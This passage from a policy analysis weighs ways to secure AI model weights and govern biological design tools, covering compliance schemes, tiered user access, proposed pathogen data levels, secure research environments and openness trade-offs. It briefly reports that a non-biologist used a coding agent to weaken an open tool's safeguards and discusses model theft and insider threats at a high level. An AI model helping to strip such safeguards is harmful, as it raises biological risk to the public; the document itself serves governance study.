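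Opponents object that strict rules favour large companies. If compliance cost every company $50 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 10 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.25 per cent. Strict rules could also slow research at every company they cover, and might be out of date by the time officials finished writing them. A threshold based on revenue or computing power would spare small developers, but they can still build dangerous models.

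The federal authorisation scheme would extend the existing programme that approves cloud services for government use. It could start without a new law, and officials could demand more protection for more sensitive uses. Companies that wanted government contracts would have a clear reason to take part. The scheme's main weakness is that a developer could decline the contracts and keep a dangerous model poorly guarded. Even a participant might secure only the systems that serve the government and leave other copies of the same weights less protected. A company might also fear losing its authorisation over a political dispute unrelated to security, such as Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon in February 2026 over the terms of military use.

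An industry scheme would put the people who know the equipment in charge of the standard. They could revise it faster than a regulator, and companies might take the rules more seriously if they had helped write them. A public register would show customers and insurers which companies had passed an outside audit. But a consortium that needs its largest members to stay has a reason to keep the requirements easy. Certificates can also be misleading, as the payment-card scanners that missed known flaws show.

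Voluntary collaboration imposes no new rules, so it has the least effect on research and small firms. Its main strength is that governments can offer help a company cannot buy, including intelligence about foreign spies, tests by skilled state hackers and access to official vetting. Companies would need this help under the other three approaches too, so governments could start offering it before they decide whether to regulate. Voluntary collaboration alone would do little about a company that chose not to take part.

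Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous people expect AI to become and how far market incentives can contain the risk. If the theft of a model could cause a catastrophe, the case for enforced standards is strong, because the other approaches let the least careful developer opt out. The cost to small companies would then be a reason to help them comply. They could rent space in an accredited facility instead of building one, although the landlord's guards and administrators would become possible insider threats.

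## Does containment work for biological design tools?

All four approaches suit companies that want to keep their models private, but many makers of biological design tools want to give theirs away. Most of these tools pose no substantial risk, and scientists use them to develop vaccines, medicines and crops. A few could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, but guarding one of those achieves little if another laboratory publishes something similar.

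### Small files from university laboratories

Design tools can be cheap to make. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The small guarded site described earlier would spend $6 million a year on security staff, which is 120 times the lower figure.

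Training compute is also a poor guide to danger. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) compares two tools with a threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, that required reports on biological models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, exceeded the threshold at 1.38 × 10²³ operations. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that do not exist in nature, took about one 645th as many and would not have had to be reported. California's SB 53 has a similar gap because its threshold also depends partly on computing power.

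Some leading tools are open to everyone, while others are available to almost nobody. Teran's spring *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) lists RFdiffusion3 and Boltz-2 as open, while Isomorphic Labs keeps its latest model private. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes intermediate access arrangements for AlphaFold 3 and ESM3. File sizes in the table assume two bytes per parameter.

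| Tool | What it does | Size or training effort | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Predicts the effects of changes to DNA and writes new sequences | 7 or 40 billion parameters (14 or 80 gigabytes) | Anyone can download the weights |
| ESM3 | Designs proteins | 1.4 billion parameters (about 3 gigabytes) in the open version, 98 billion in the largest | Academics can download the small version; larger ones run on the developer's servers |
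| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules | 1.38 × 10²³ operations | Anyone can use a hosted version; non-commercial researchers can get the weights |
| RFdiffusion3 | Designs proteins atom by atom | 2.14 × 10²⁰ operations for the original RFdiffusion | Anyone can download it |
| Boltz-2 | Predicts structures | About a quarter of AlphaFold 3's computing for its predecessor, Boltz-1 | Anyone can download it |
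| IsoDDE | Designs drugs | Not published | Isomorphic Labs only |

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 leading tools that rated 13 red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that eight of the 13 red tools (61.5 per cent) were fully open, and that the assessment found no link between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it.

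The field is less open than its reputation suggests. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that developers had published weights for only about 23 per cent of the models in its database, the code needed to run the model for 58 per cent, and training data for 46 per cent. Withholding the weights does not always protect a tool, because a competent team with the training code, the data and enough computing power can train an equivalent.

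### Who may download a tool, and who may only use it

Carter and Butchello based their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, on six case studies and interviews with 15 other people. Under the framework, a developer first judges how much a tool could help someone cause harm and gives it one of four risk levels. The developer then decides whether to hand over the whole model or run it on a server that users can query (hosted access).

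| Risk level | Example | Who may have a full copy | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether two proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has tested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
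| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and checked against new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

The checks on users become stricter in the same way. An "identifiable, legitimate" user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a suitable institution. To confirm that a user has a reason for access, the host might hold a video call or look at government identification, and then check their publications or employer. To confirm a specific project, it would also examine funding documents and perhaps contact a colleague who knows the plans.

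These checks are far lighter than the FBI assessment for people who handle listed pathogens. They establish who someone is and whether their stated work is plausible, but reveal little about their intentions. Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax mailer, would probably have passed at every level, since he was a published researcher at a government laboratory.

Hosted access gives some protection after the check, because the operator can log queries, question anyone who suddenly sends thousands, and refuse requests about dangerous pathogens. Someone with a full copy can remove such safeguards and pass the copy on. At levels 3 and 4 the licence should forbid sharing, but that does not prevent theft. Carter and Butchello therefore suggest that developers could let approved users work with the weights only on a protected system that blocks downloads, similar to the weight enclave described earlier.

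A university laboratory would struggle to run any of this. If 1,000 people a year applied to use a tool, basic checks at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. Full project checks at five hours each would take 5,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly three employees. Rivera argues that most academic groups could not afford even the servers, and that biologists are poorly placed to decide which strangers to trust.

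Academics also have little to gain from restricting access to their tools. A University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees wrote in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that such committees have only recently begun to value open software, and that most would not give the same credit for a restricted release. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms. Staff at US national laboratories told them that the laboratories already had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures to run one, though foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the American government.

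### Five levels for pathogen data

A different proposal would restrict the data used to train the tools. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) defines five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), and *Science* published a version of the scheme in February 2026. The levels do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main control |
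|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How animal viruses survive, spread between species or escape detection | Accredited identity and hardware keys |
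| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and drugs | Approval of each use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening in advance, with the tightest monitoring |

The scheme would cover only new data. A scientist would classify a project before collecting anything, and an institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. A new government body, the Pathogen Data Board, would write the rules and review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also bind privately funded researchers, whereas many existing American rules bind only institutions that take government grants.

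Some evidence suggests that withholding training data limits what a tool can do. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. ESM3 also did worse on viruses when its developers removed viral proteins. But the sequences missing from Evo 2 were public, so other researchers were later able to restore part of the lost ability by training the model on them. Leaving data out of one model is a weak safeguard unless the data are also hard to get.

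The scheme could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same Virginia academic, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using it weeks before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Studies of how the virus attached to human cells might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but a committee would have had to recognise the danger in January, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread. Lifting restrictions automatically when doctors report a new human disease would be faster, although it would open some data for outbreaks that turn out to be minor.

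### Bringing the code to the data

For BDL-3 and BDL-4, Bloomfield and colleagues propose secure research environments, which health researchers call trusted research environments. A researcher gets approval, writes an analysis program and sends it to a closed computer system that holds the data. The program runs there, and staff check the results before releasing them. The researcher never receives a copy of the data.

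Health services have worked this way for years. OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse the records of patients in England, the SAIL Databank runs a similar service in Wales, and the United States built one for COVID-19 records. OpenSAFELY's users write their programs using dummy data, and the service publishes a log of every job it runs on the real records. Two trained checkers review each set of results.

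Accreditation covers both people and places. For much British government data outside the health service, the UK Statistics Authority accredits the secure environment, the project and the researcher, who must take a course and pass a test. SAIL is one of the accredited environments. All of Us, an American programme that links volunteers' genomes to their medical histories, requires the researcher's institution to sign a contract and the researcher to pass an exam. Once approved, the researcher must describe each new project but doesn't have to apply again.

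That arrangement avoids a common complaint. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see genetic data, and scientists have called some decisions arbitrary and found them hard to appeal. Checking results also takes staff. If a service released 5,000 sets of results a year and two people each spent half an hour on every set, it would need almost three full-time checkers.

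Controls on health data are an imperfect precedent for controls on design tools. A medical researcher usually wants averages, which a checker reviews for groups small enough that someone could recognise a patient. A protein designer wants the sequence itself, and a checker can't tell from it what an unfamiliar protein does. Automated screening would help, but mostly with sequences that resemble known threats. The precedent fits better when researchers want to measure how well a model performs, since a score reveals much less than a design.

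One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees called a biological model a condensed form of its training data, so letting a researcher take home weights trained inside such an environment could undo the protection. Bloomfield and colleagues would ban the export of weights trained on the most hazardous data. The environment would then have to host the finished model and have enough AI chips to train and run it. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* suggests national laboratories such as Los Alamos, which already combine powerful computers, secure data systems and biological laboratories.

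### What if a similar tool is already public?

Guards cannot contain biological design tools that are already public. For closed tools, the risk is that someone else builds an equivalent. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Boltz-1 in four months. According to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026), it appeared six months after AlphaFold 3 and had comparable abilities.

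AI agents could shorten that interval. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from published papers and open software. In a small test, Righetti and colleagues found that an AI engineer with no biology background could use a coding agent to weaken an open tool's safeguards, but they thought this added little risk because better public models existed.

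According to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, Epoch AI estimated that the best general models with published weights were about four months behind the leading ones. In October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If these gaps hold, a thief who steals a leading model at release gains a few months over someone who waits for a comparable model with published weights.

A lead of a few months may still justify the guards, particularly for models with dangerous hacking skills. Developers use some models privately before releasing them and never release others, so their lead over open models can be longer than these figures suggest. The gap will also stay this short only if companies keep publishing their weights. Teran reports that Alibaba, a major Chinese developer of open models, may be moving towards closed releases.

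Neither estimate covers biological design tools. Sometimes closed design tools have no lead over open ones, because the best tool is itself open. In other cases the lead is unknown, because a company has published too little about its tool to allow a comparison.

### What can a few months buy?

A delay is useful only if someone strengthens defences during it. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example. Anthropic first gave the model to about 50 partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws and could start fixing them before similar models spread.

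Biologists have fewer quick fixes. Companies that make DNA to order could use early access to a new design tool to find dangerous designs that their screening software misses, then update the software. Public health laboratories could check that their diagnostic tests still work. Trump and colleagues think these updates and checks may take weeks or months, so the 30 days of early government access in a June 2026 US executive order on cybersecurity would be too short. They would end the delay before a tool's release when a specified task, such as an audit or a screening update, is finished.

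Four months would not be enough for a vaccine. Regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists shared the genome, and its developers knew which virus they were targeting. Better screening protects against many possible designs, but only where DNA suppliers use it. Screening was voluntary for American suppliers in early 2026, when two senators introduced a bill to make it compulsory.

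The delay could be much longer for a tool trained on restricted data. AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that cost about $12 billion to produce over several decades. Anyone copying the tool could download the data and pay only for the training. If the data had been secret, a rival would have had to repeat much of the laboratory work or steal the results. Guarding a tool therefore makes most sense when its developer also controls data nobody else has.

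Experts disagree about how often a lack of data will limit models. Some of the people Teran interviewed thought biologists already had enough data and needed only better models to connect it. For example, Evo's developers took a model trained on DNA sequences, trained it further on related viruses, and used it to design 302 versions of a virus that infects bacteria, 16 of which worked. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their levels if models can learn dangerous abilities from sequences alone.

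The data would also need protection. A table of a million laboratory measurements might take up only 100 megabytes, so the cap on outgoing traffic would protect it even less than it protects a small model.

### The case for openness

Closed tools are harder to check. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in 2024 without the code, a group of scientists complained that even the reviewers had not seen it. The hosted version allowed only ten submissions a day and a fixed set of small molecules, which was too restrictive for a proper test. Rivera adds that such restrictions push other groups to spend time and money rebuilding the same tool. Secrecy also makes oversight harder, since outsiders can't assess the dangers of a model they never see.

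Checks on users tend to favour people at famous universities over those at new or poor institutions, particularly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Hosting models online can partly make up for this, because a scientist without a powerful computer gains little from an 80-gigabyte download but could use the same model through a web page. Carter and Butchello recommend free or cheap hosting, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than an automatic check to judge unusual applications.

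Scientists working on defenses also need the dangerous material. Data on how a virus escapes immunity can help someone design a worse virus, but it can also help vaccine makers prepare for the next variant. Many of these scientists need to retrain a tool on their own results. Some hosted systems allow this without revealing the weights, but scientists who want to change the model's design need a full copy of it.

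Rivera concluded in September 2025 that managed access was not yet appropriate for existing tools, because nobody had defined the threats clearly and the burden on honest researchers would probably outweigh the benefit. This argument is persuasive for most tools, but less so for a new tool trained on unpublished data about what makes a pathogen more dangerous, because a mistake would be permanent and the tool would have few legitimate users.

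Developers have to identify such a tool early. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes a review before training whenever a model will use sensitive biological data or seems likely to gain a dangerous ability. By the time developers are ready to publish, it may be too late to arrange hosting, and most scientific journals and many funders expect authors to make their data and tools openly available.
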